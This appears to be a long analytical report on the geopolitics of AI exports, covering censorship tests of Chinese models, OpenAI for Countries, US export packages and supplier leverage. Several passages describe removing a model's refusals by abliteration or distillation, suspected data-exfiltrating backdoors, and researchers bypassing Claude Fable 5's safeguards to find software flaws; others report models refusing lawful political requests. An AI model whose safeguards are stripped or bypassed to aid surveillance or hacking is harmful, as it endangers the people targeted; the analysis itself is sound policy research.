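In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. The underlying rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*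 gives DeepSeek V3.1's rate as 5% of responses in English and 12% in Chinese.

The release also promoted American AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Brazil's government could apply the same advice to OpenAI. Academic researchers without that motive have found the same tendency, so the finding is more credible than its promotional presentation suggests.

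The language of the question makes a large difference. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the censorship in Spanish and Arabic as minimal. These results suggest that customers in Latin America or the Middle East would encounter much less censorship than customers in China. The scores are not comparable with those for DeepSeek because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions.

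CAISI's tests in 2026 have focused more on what Chinese models can do. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in fields such as mathematics and software, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking.

A more revealing political test came from academics that September. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as a petition. They wrote each one in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The share of requests that the models refused was:

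| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities, steering the user towards official channels instead. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They often refused even when the proposed activity supported the government.

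These refusals mainly protect the Chinese government. A protester in Lima could probably get help from a Chinese model with most requests of this kind, so the Peruvian government would gain little from the restrictions. Liu and colleagues did not test requests about other autocracies, and a model might respond differently to requests about Beijing's partners. Their design also cannot separate the effect of Chinese regulation from that of training data or general caution.

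Beijing's influence also reaches American models. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported for *Fortune*, in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, that the models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The *Nature* paper traces the influence to state-controlled media in the models' training text.

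Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked a model from Nvidia, the American chipmaker, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave "yes" a probability of 91% when the question was in the simplified characters of mainland China, 6% when the same sentence was in the traditional characters of Taiwan, and 3% when it was in English. A company in a democracy can therefore unintentionally sell a product that repeats an authoritarian government's position.

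### When the buyer runs the model itself

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. A ministry in another country that runs a downloaded copy avoids part of the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the censorship trained into DeepSeek-R1's weights from the filters on the company's servers, which interrupt or overwrite answers in its official app. The filters do not come with the download, and the ministry can alter the trained behaviour through further training or by editing the weights.

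How well this works depends on the method. One popular edit, called abliteration, removes the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Ko tested an edited version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It no longer refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, whether asked in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese or English. Placing a four-sentence instruction before the questions had a much larger effect, raising the edited model's score to between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's). Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and tested only two pairs of heavily compressed models, but any buyer could try such an instruction at almost no cost.

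A buyer can also train a new model on a Chinese model's answers, a technique called distillation. The American company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model had claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model said the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT compared answers to 152 pairs of prompts but tried only one pairing of models. CTGT also sells distilled models, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the test.

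The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Officials also fear backdoors that would send out users' information, though Semafor notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of any.

For repression, the more important change is that the supplier loses control. Once a government has its own copy of a model, the developer cannot see how it is used or switch it off. A licence may forbid surveillance, but an interior ministry that runs the model on its own computers can ignore the licence. It can also remove an American model's refusal to help the secret police, using the same techniques that others use to remove censorship from Chinese models. OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta have all released open-weight models, so American suppliers give up this control too.

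### When the supplier keeps control

A company that runs the service on its own servers can still enforce limits by cutting off a customer, even a military unit of a close American ally. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit, but only after journalists reported that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A government that keeps its surveillance secret is less likely to be cut off, and one that loses a supplier may find another.

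A 2025 Associated Press investigation reported that American companies had supplied technology for surveillance in China, the country that advocates of democratic AI most want to contain. The courts and elections that restrain the American government do not restrain a company's foreign sales unless a law or export rule covers them.

Few companies have filled that gap with their own rules. Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American companies in the trade study had published a policy against such exports. IBM's ban depended on the buyer's type of regime, Microsoft's covered police departments, and Google's covered all governments.

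These bans do not explain why American exports leaned less towards autocracies than Chinese ones. Microsoft announced the first ban in 2018, and American exports leaned, if anything, more towards mature democracies before then. The bans may have stopped particular sales, but they did not visibly change the overall pattern. A company will probably find it harder to refuse its own government than a foreign one, because its own government can punish it at home.

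### The buyer's institutions

The trade study also includes the nearest thing to a direct comparison between suppliers. It measures how the quality of elections changed in each country between 2005–2007 and about 2020, with an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and election monitoring. It then relates that change to how much surveillance AI the country imported in years of high unrest. These are the estimated changes for each additional standard deviation of imports, before the study adds any controls:

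| Buyers | Supplier | Change in election quality | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | China | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | United States | −0.67 | 0.36 |
| Mature democracies | China | +0.09 | 0.03 |

The results differ more by the buyer's political system than by the supplier's country. In autocracies and weak democracies, elections got worse alongside imports from both China and the United States. The estimate for American imports is slightly larger but much less certain, and its 95% interval just includes zero. Mature democracies that bought from China saw no clear decline, and their estimates with controls fall on both sides of zero.

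Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused the decline. A ruler determined to stay in power may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same effort. Each estimate also rests on only about 46 countries, and some governments may have bought from both suppliers. The study's evidence on later democratisation is weaker still. Among autocracies and weak democracies, 1 of the 21 that imported more than the median amount from China during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23.

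Democratic institutions also protect some people better than others. Israel holds competitive elections, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in them, so pressure from voters does little to protect Palestinians there from surveillance by the Israeli military unit.

Of the three channels, the evidence is strongest for the buyer's institutions, although it is correlational and nobody has measured how much of the effect they explain. Design clearly changes what a model will say about China. It may also explain why governments facing unrest turn to Chinese surveillance products, but no one has separated its effect from those of price and subsidy. The evidence is weakest for suppliers' conditions, since it consists mainly of individual cases such as Microsoft's. Yet in a country like the United Arab Emirates, where no legislature can stop the rulers from misusing AI, the main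 safeguard would have to come from an American supplier's conditions.

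## How company deals and United States export packages work

Two programmes set many of the conditions for exporting American AI. OpenAI negotiates agreements through OpenAI for Countries. The US Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which produced its first menu of packages for foreign buyers in November 2026. The two overlap because OpenAI is a lead company in the Commerce programme, which also supports OpenAI's agreement with Chile.

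### What OpenAI offers a country

OpenAI for Countries grew out of Stargate, a project to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 with President Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI offered partner countries local data centres, a localised ChatGPT and help raising a national start-up fund. In return, the countries would invest in Stargate.

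A local data centre can keep a country's health or tax records inside its borders, which OpenAI presents as support for the country's data sovereignty. But storing the data locally does not give the country control over the model that processes it. A hospital could keep every patient file in the country and still lose the service if OpenAI withdrew the model.

The start-up fund would combine local money with OpenAI's to help new companies form around the data centre. OpenAI would then own part of companies that probably also buy its models. A founder who wanted to switch to a cheaper rival might have to explain the decision to OpenAI, which would be both her investor and her current supplier.

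Money also flows the other way, from partners into Stargate. At the launch, OpenAI said that partners would help expand the "global" Stargate project and thereby support continued American leadership in AI. In a security paper added to the announcement ten days later, OpenAI more specifically described commitments to expand Stargate in the United States.

The effect on power between countries depends on the size of these commitments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 20 gigawatts of AI data centres and a partner has none. The partner builds 5 gigawatts at home and pays for another 5 in the United States. The United States now has 25 gigawatts and the partner has 5, a fifth as much, but the gap is still 20 gigawatts. If the partner always pays for as much capacity in the United States as it builds at home, the gap stays the same however much it builds. The partner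 may earn a return on its American investment, but the data centres it paid for there remain under American law.

OpenAI said it would do all this in coordination with the US government, but did not say whether officials could veto a partner. In the security paper, it mentions working with export control officials, who can in any case block a project by refusing a licence for its chips.

### Who controls the models

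OpenAI opens the security paper with the three aims that guide the programme:

- to "extend and maintain our technology leadership"
- to build a broad international coalition that promotes "U.S.-built democratic AI"
- to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America

The word "our" in the first aim could refer to OpenAI or to the United States, and the company may see little difference between the two. Under the third aim, a partner country can have a good data centre, but the best ones stay in America. OpenAI also writes that the programme should serve the public good and strengthen alliances, so American leadership is not its only stated purpose, but none of the aims gives partners a share in decisions.

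Nobody may access OpenAI's information systems, intellectual property or models without the company's direct approval. The paper does not mention model weights, but the rule presumably covers them, since they are the part most worth stealing. If so, an energy ministry that hosts a model in its own building could not let its engineers inspect the weights unless OpenAI agreed.

Such a rule makes sense because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. Amodei's worry that a host government might seize a data centre also applies here. The drawback is that the host has to trust OpenAI's account of what the model does.

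OpenAI also reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some models may be too dangerous for some locations. It does this under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. So a country that has paid for a data centre has no assurance that it will receive OpenAI's newest model.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule and removed the control on weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government still controls exports of advanced chips, but whether to place a model's weights abroad is now mainly up to the company that owns them.

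### What localisation may change

A localised model has to reflect local language, law and culture, and governments may want it to reflect their politics too. OpenAI set limits on localisation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), drawing them from its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

Localisation may change a model's language and tone. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI is testing for students in Estonia also includes the local curriculum and teaching methods. Localisation must not change the substance of the facts that ChatGPT presents or the balance between them. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in the same response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also label anything added.

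If a country banned criticism of its king, these rules would not let ChatGPT claim that everybody admires him. ChatGPT could leave out the criticism, as long as it told the user that the law had required it to remove something. This partly answers the worry that a localised ChatGPT would avoid political dissent, because although it might do so, the user would know. Some of the Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested did worse, giving false answers without any warning. Still, removing all criticism changes the balance of an answer, so the exception for local law is in tension with the rule on balance.

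The duty to disclose omissions applies to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so it does not cover a chatbot that a ministry builds on an OpenAI model. OpenAI also has rules it calls red lines, which apply to every deployment and forbid the use of its models for mass surveillance, persecution, large-scale manipulation or the erosion of participation in civic life.

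OpenAI writes its red lines, interprets them and decides whether a customer has broken them. As written, they would protect people in an autocracy better than any of their own country's laws, but OpenAI can enforce them only if it learns of a violation. Microsoft learned what the Israeli unit was doing with its services only from journalists. Estonia is an easy place to test localisation because its government has little reason to ask for censorship. A harder test would be for OpenAI to work with a government that demanded omissions and to publish what it had agreed to.

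### The deals so far

OpenAI first aimed for ten projects. Reuters counted eleven participating countries in January 2026, and at least two more have since reached agreements. Malta agreed in May to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Chile followed in November. OpenAI has also courted Canada for data centres through George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads its work with countries.

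These agreements have little in common beyond the programme's name. The Emirates are getting a very large data centre, Estonia has an education pilot, Malta has subscriptions and Chile has a memorandum about training and advice. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, signed four more deals with OpenAI in November 2026 that cover permits and investments. The number of countries is therefore a poor measure of how much capability has moved abroad. One data centre in Abu Dhabi may change a state's position more than free subscriptions in ten countries the size of Malta.

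### How the government's export packages work

Altman testified to the Senate that he wanted the whole world on the US stack, and within three months that aim was close to official policy. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The order's stated goals are to preserve American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

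In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described the programme's rollout as late and sometimes confusing. Companies could apply from April to June, and in July the department's trade arm reported 78 applications in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By the time it announced results, the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program. Another executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language, as a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. The new term covers ordinary products such as customer-service software, so it does not refer to the superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman fear.

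The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for applicants. A consortium is a standing team of companies, led by an American "anchor member", that can supply the whole AI stack. The Commerce Department divides the stack into five layers: hardware (including cloud services), data systems, models, security and applications.

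A buyer can take only some of the layers. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes one consortium, led by Salesforce, an American business-software company. The consortium's package runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture and uses Informatica software to manage data. Its AI agents run on models from Salesforce or other companies.

Different layers have different nationality rules. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Suppose a package includes $1 billion of hardware, of which $600 million is chips and servers made entirely in Taiwan. At most 40% of the value then comes from US manufacturing, even if engineers in California designed every chip. The package misses the threshold, but Commerce may ask for changes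 or accept it anyway. Meeting the threshold does not guarantee acceptance.

For a model to qualify for a package, Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to it. A foreign open-weight model can still qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it. Models from "countries of concern", a category defined in American law, are excluded even when their weights are open. Suppliers of data systems, security and applications may be foreign as long as they are not from one of these countries.

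The notice makes an exception to the hardware and model rules for foreign companies it calls National Champion Enterprises. If the commerce secretary finds that such a company's participation serves the American national interest, it may supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. A South Korean company's closed model could therefore go into a package for South Korea but not into one for Vietnam.

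The commerce secretary also decides whether each package as a whole serves the national interest, after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The officials consider whether the applicants have followed the rules, how far the package advances the order's goals, what risks it poses to national security and how good its cybersecurity is. Because there is no fixed scoring formula, the executive has wide discretion over which companies receive help. Rejected applicants have no published score to dispute, but they may revise their proposals and apply again.

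Selected groups can receive introductions to foreign governments, priority review of their export licences and referrals for federal financing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026. But the Commerce Department doesn't guarantee a licence or a loan, and a foreign buyer can still choose another supplier.

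Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. Only 19 companies lead them, because several lead more than one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and Palo Alto Networks are among the 19. Foreign buyers thus have more choice than a single supplier would give them, but a fairly small group of American companies leads all the consortia. Since one company can join several consortia, two packages with different leaders may depend on the same chips or model.

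A second route, for "on-demand" consortia, opened for applications on 30 November. Companies form these consortia to pursue a particular foreign deal and need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* that these consortia can receive the same kinds of government support as the standing groups. This route may suit buyers better, because few governments need to replace everything from chips to applications at once.

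Press reports in November also described a plan to name more than two dozen American "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The benefits described in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* match those of the exports programme, so the plan may be part of it. The label can be confusing because the programme's own rules use "national champion" to mean a foreign company.

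### Stargate UAE and OpenAI for Chile

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In a related agreement with the US government, the UAE committed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

OpenAI describes Chile's agreement as a memorandum with the science ministry to explore the use of AI in the ministry's administration, train civil servants and support start-ups. It involves no construction and no commitment to invest or buy, and the two sides will agree later on specific activities and access to technology. Of the main parts of OpenAI's original offer, Chile gets no data centre, national fund or localised ChatGPT, and it does not have to invest in Stargate.

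| | Stargate UAE | OpenAI for Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the main assets | G42 builds the site; OpenAI owns its models | OpenAI owns its models |
| Who operates the system | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI runs its models; a joint committee plans their use |
| Who pays | Presumably G42 for construction; the Emirates also fund American data centres | Nobody in Chile at first; public agencies pay for later projects |
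| Who must license it | US Commerce Department, for the chips | No chip shipments, so no chip licence |
| Who can stop it | Washington, OpenAI or the Emirati government | Either party |

In the Emirates, each party can stop a different part of the project. Commerce can refuse chips. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips there unless everyone involved in the transaction is on a preapproved list, as Holland & Knight explain. The same rule restricts whom the data centre may serve, so it would need another licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. OpenAI can withhold a new model. The Emirati government controls the land and the electricity, so it could shut down or seize the site, but that would not enable it to replace the chips or obtain OpenAI's next model.

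Washington has the most control while the data centre is still growing, because the Emirates need more chips and Washington can threaten to refuse the next shipment. The Emirates gain some leverage as the chips arrive and OpenAI's customers in the region come to rely on the site.

The Chilean agreement is easier to leave. The government calls it non-binding and non-exclusive, and says the training will not use citizens' personal information or confidential state databases, according to ABC Color's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026). The first phase is free, but public agencies will pay for any specific projects they choose to develop, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026), which reports that the announcement gave no amounts. The agreement may still influence later purchases, because civil servants who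 have trained on ChatGPT and designed their procedures around it may prefer OpenAI when the paid phase begins.

The committee that runs the project will make this more likely. Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) reports that it should meet monthly at first and will choose which public bodies and uses have priority. It will judge success by the time people feel they have saved, service quality and user satisfaction. These are sensible measures for a public service, but they do not show whether a rival's product would have done the same for less.

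Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy who leads the Frente Amplio party, objects that the committee lets a supplier help define the state's needs before any public tender. She also complains that the government has not explained what will happen to Chileans' data, at a time when Chile has postponed its new data protection law until December 2027. The government's assurance about personal data answers the part of this complaint that concerns training. It does not answer her objection about tenders, because even a non-exclusive agreement can give one company an early advantage.

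Chile's government had not published the memorandum, and newspapers reported that Yeomans had formally asked the minister for it. She may not get the text, but in the Emirates no opposition party can question a minister about Stargate. The Emirati deal therefore faces less scrutiny at home than the Chilean one, even though it gives OpenAI's partner much more capability.

### What buyers are supposed to gain

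American officials argue that the exports also serve the countries that buy them. The U.S. Department of Commerce quoted William Kimmitt, its official in charge of international trade, as saying that the programme would deliver secure systems to "trusted partners" and help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". OpenAI says that few countries can develop a frontier model themselves and that governments ask it for "sovereign AI they can build with us".

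Much of this is plausible. Chile would probably spend a great deal to train a model worse than those it can already use. A package whose security tools, data systems and applications already work together could save a small government years of effort. Applicants to the exports programme must also describe their privacy and security measures, so officials check something a buyer with few specialists could easily miss.

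The claim about sovereignty is weaker. A government might call an AI system sovereign because its data stay in the country, because the model works in the national language, or because nobody abroad can switch it off. Full AI sovereignty means being able to use, govern and keep running AI without another state's permission, which requires the last of these. OpenAI's offer covers data and language, but OpenAI and the US government can still withhold models and chips. Calling this arrangement "sovereign" is misleading, even though foreign customers may knowingly accept the dependence.

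"Trusted" also has two uses. Officials use it for American systems that buyers can rely on, but on its *AI Consortia* page the U.S. Department of Commerce uses it for the buyers, promising help with deals for "trusted foreign buyers". Buyers can judge American products for themselves, but the U.S. government decides which buyers count as trusted.

### Whether democracy is a condition

Neither programme requires a buyer to be a democracy. OpenAI's red lines restrict what governments may do with a model, whatever their political system. The company has also published principles for its work with countries, but it still signed the four new deals with Abu Dhabi. Altman wants the whole world on the American stack, which is hard to combine with a test of democracy because much of the world would fail it.

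The export programme tests for nationality and security, so under its rules "democratic AI" amounts to American AI. Commerce may approve a package for any foreign market if it decides that this serves the US national interest, and none of the considerations listed for that decision concerns elections, courts or civil rights. An applicant has a stronger case where American support could sway a buyer who is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. A closed French or South Korean model cannot go into a package for a third country, although both countries are democracies. An Emirati company could apply to be the national champion in a package for the Emirates.

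Chip exports follow a similar pattern. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, a hereditary monarchy, through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. Four days earlier, the new chip rule had imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and Indonesia, the last two of which hold competitive elections. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report on their shipments, so an American company in São Paulo can avoid a requirement that applies to its Brazilian competitor.

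The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the requirement by citing the risk that buyers in these five countries will divert chips to others. This is a legitimate concern for a government that wants to keep advanced chips from China, but it has little to do with democracy. Lehane's proposed tiers also ranked countries partly by whether they let chips be diverted.

There are two reasonable arguments for leaving democracy out. Where a Chinese company would otherwise supply the government, the American product may at least come with limits on its use. And a test based on the type of government would miss abuses by elected ones. Both arguments depend on limits that protect people living under the buyer's government, as OpenAI's red lines are supposed to do. In the Qatar announcement, Commerce mentions requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and says it will monitor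 compliance. These can help keep chips and computing power away from unapproved users, but they would not stop an approved Qatari ministry from using the chips to monitor people in Qatar.

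## How foreign customers come to depend on one country

The Emirates need Washington's permission for each new shipment of advanced chips, so the United States keeps its bargaining power long after the first contract. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general pattern in the journal *International Security* in 2019 and called it "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

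One of the main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. Nobody designed it to give governments leverage, but almost every bank needed it. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

A state can use a hub for coercion only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. The United States has both, and uses them to impose export controls and sanctions. But it also depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Because the dependence is mutual, the side that could better withstand a break has more leverage.

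### Chips, cloud, models and the cost of leaving

A government can cut off a foreign customer's supply of new chips by refusing an export licence, but the effect is slow because chips that have already arrived keep running. A refusal does the most harm while the data centre is still growing, as in the Emirates.

A cloud provider can close a customer's account within minutes, and it can see who its customers are and roughly how much computing they use. Cloud services therefore produce both of Farrell and Newman's effects, while a chip sold outright produces little of either once it has left the country.

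A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can also withdraw it at any moment, or keep the old version running and withhold the new one. It may hold records of how customers use the model. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. That is a reasonable precaution, but a foreign ministry using Fable leaves a month of its data with a company subject to American law. Open-weight models are much less of a chokepoint once the ministry has downloaded a copy, though the developer may not publish the next model.

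Customers depend on updates even when nobody threatens to cut off the service. A hospital whose software stops receiving security fixes becomes easier to attack each month, and a bank using an older AI model may miss flaws that attackers can find with a newer one.

Finally, the customer may find it expensive to leave. Suppose a tax office pays $10 million a year for an AI service and a rival offers an equivalent one for $8 million. If moving the data, rewriting the software and retraining the staff would cost $9 million, the tax office would need four and a half years to recover the expense. The supplier can raise its price considerably before such a customer leaves. The supplier's government can likewise press for a political favour, because the customer's government may accept a condition it dislikes rather than pay to switch.

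### When dependence is the aim

Some advocates of American exports see this dependence as an advantage. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to the Commerce Department's request for public advice on designing its exports programme. IFP said the programme should count cloud services run by American companies as exports, and should ideally favour them over hardware sales, citing speed, scalability, security and "stickiness".

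IFP used "stickiness" to mean that customers who rent computing, software platforms and applications keep paying, which ties commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". A Chinese competitor would then have to match the whole service, whereas a customer who had bought only American chips could still run Chinese software on them. IFP listed the operator's power to check who its customers are and revoke their access if necessary under security. That power can stop a smuggler from renting chips for a Chinese laboratory, but it could also be used against a government that had annoyed Washington.

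IFP does not speak for the government. The Commerce Department included cloud services in the programme's hardware layer, but that does not show that officials shared IFP's reasons. IFP also proposed that officials use renewals of cloud contracts as one measure of the programme's success. Every software company wants customers who renew, but renewals would be a poor guide to customer satisfaction, since customers who cannot afford to leave also renew.

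The same document warns that the strategy could fail if buyers notice it. "Most countries want American technology, but not American dependency," IFP writes, and it expects "swing states" such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to hedge between Washington and Beijing. It advises American officials to stop using the language of dominance abroad. It also advises them to offer worried buyers data centres in their own country, tools to run their own tests on American models, and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing.

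Confidential computing protects well against the panopticon effect by preventing the operator from reading a ministry's data, but the chokepoint remains because the operator can still switch off the machine.

### Where the compute is and who runs it

The United States' leverage depends partly on how much of the world's compute it can reach. In 2025, Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu proposed examining a country's "compute sovereignty" at three levels: whether the data centres are on its territory, which country the cloud provider comes from, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can have data centres on its territory and still depend on foreign cloud providers and chip suppliers.

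The United States hosts far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, based on customs and production records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses an earlier dataset, reports that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the largest installations and China about 15%. China's share is less certain than the American one because China has also obtained smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled through 2025 is equal to roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a wide range of uncertainty.

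Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American share must be higher, because the 71% leaves out other American owners such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. That distinction matters less for power between countries than for corporate power, because both the owners and the renters are American.

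As of 2025, American companies accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those facilities, according to IFP. Building more data centres abroad can therefore make AI look more widely distributed than it is.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, shows how foreign customers come to depend on one country. It adds up the squares of the percentage shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one party has everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of compute. Country A has 75, country B has 15, and ten other countries have 1 each. The index is 75² + 15² + 10 × 1², or 5,860. Then A's companies move 20 of their units to the ten other countries, 2 to each. Suppose also that A's companies supply the chips everywhere except in B, which makes its own.

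| How the shares are counted | A | B | Each of the other ten | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location, before the move | 75 | 15 | 1 | 5,860 |
| By location, after the move | 55 | 15 | 3 | 3,340 |
| By operator, after the move | 75 | 15 | 1 | 5,860 |
| By chip supplier, after the move | 85 | 15 | 0 | 7,450 |

Concentration by location has fallen by 43%, and A's trade minister could truthfully announce that compute has spread to ten more countries. But A's companies still run 75 units, so concentration by operator has not changed, and A's government can still give those companies orders. If the companies had sold the 20 units to local operators in the ten countries, the operator index would also have fallen to 3,340. The index by chip supplier would have stayed at 7,450, so the ten countries would still need A's permission to add compute.

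The hosts do gain something from the move, since they can tax, regulate and, in an extreme case, seize the data centres. The index also doesn't measure how easily a country could do without A, which depends on whether B has compute to spare and what B would ask in return.

### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The United States placed the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, under sanctions. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. European politicians took this as proof that the United States had a "kill switch" for their computer systems.

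Microsoft disputed that account. It said it had never suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout, but it acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step. Even if only one official was disconnected, the case is troubling, because an American sanctions order led to a prosecutor in the Netherlands losing access to email at a court that most of the world's states, including every EU member, had joined.

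The case concerned one person's ordinary email account, which he quickly replaced. A court that used a frontier model to sort through evidence would have more trouble replacing it. In the autumn, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court in this case planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest test with a frontier model came a year later. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

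On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not specify the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

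The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight because several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something they could already do with a Chinese model.

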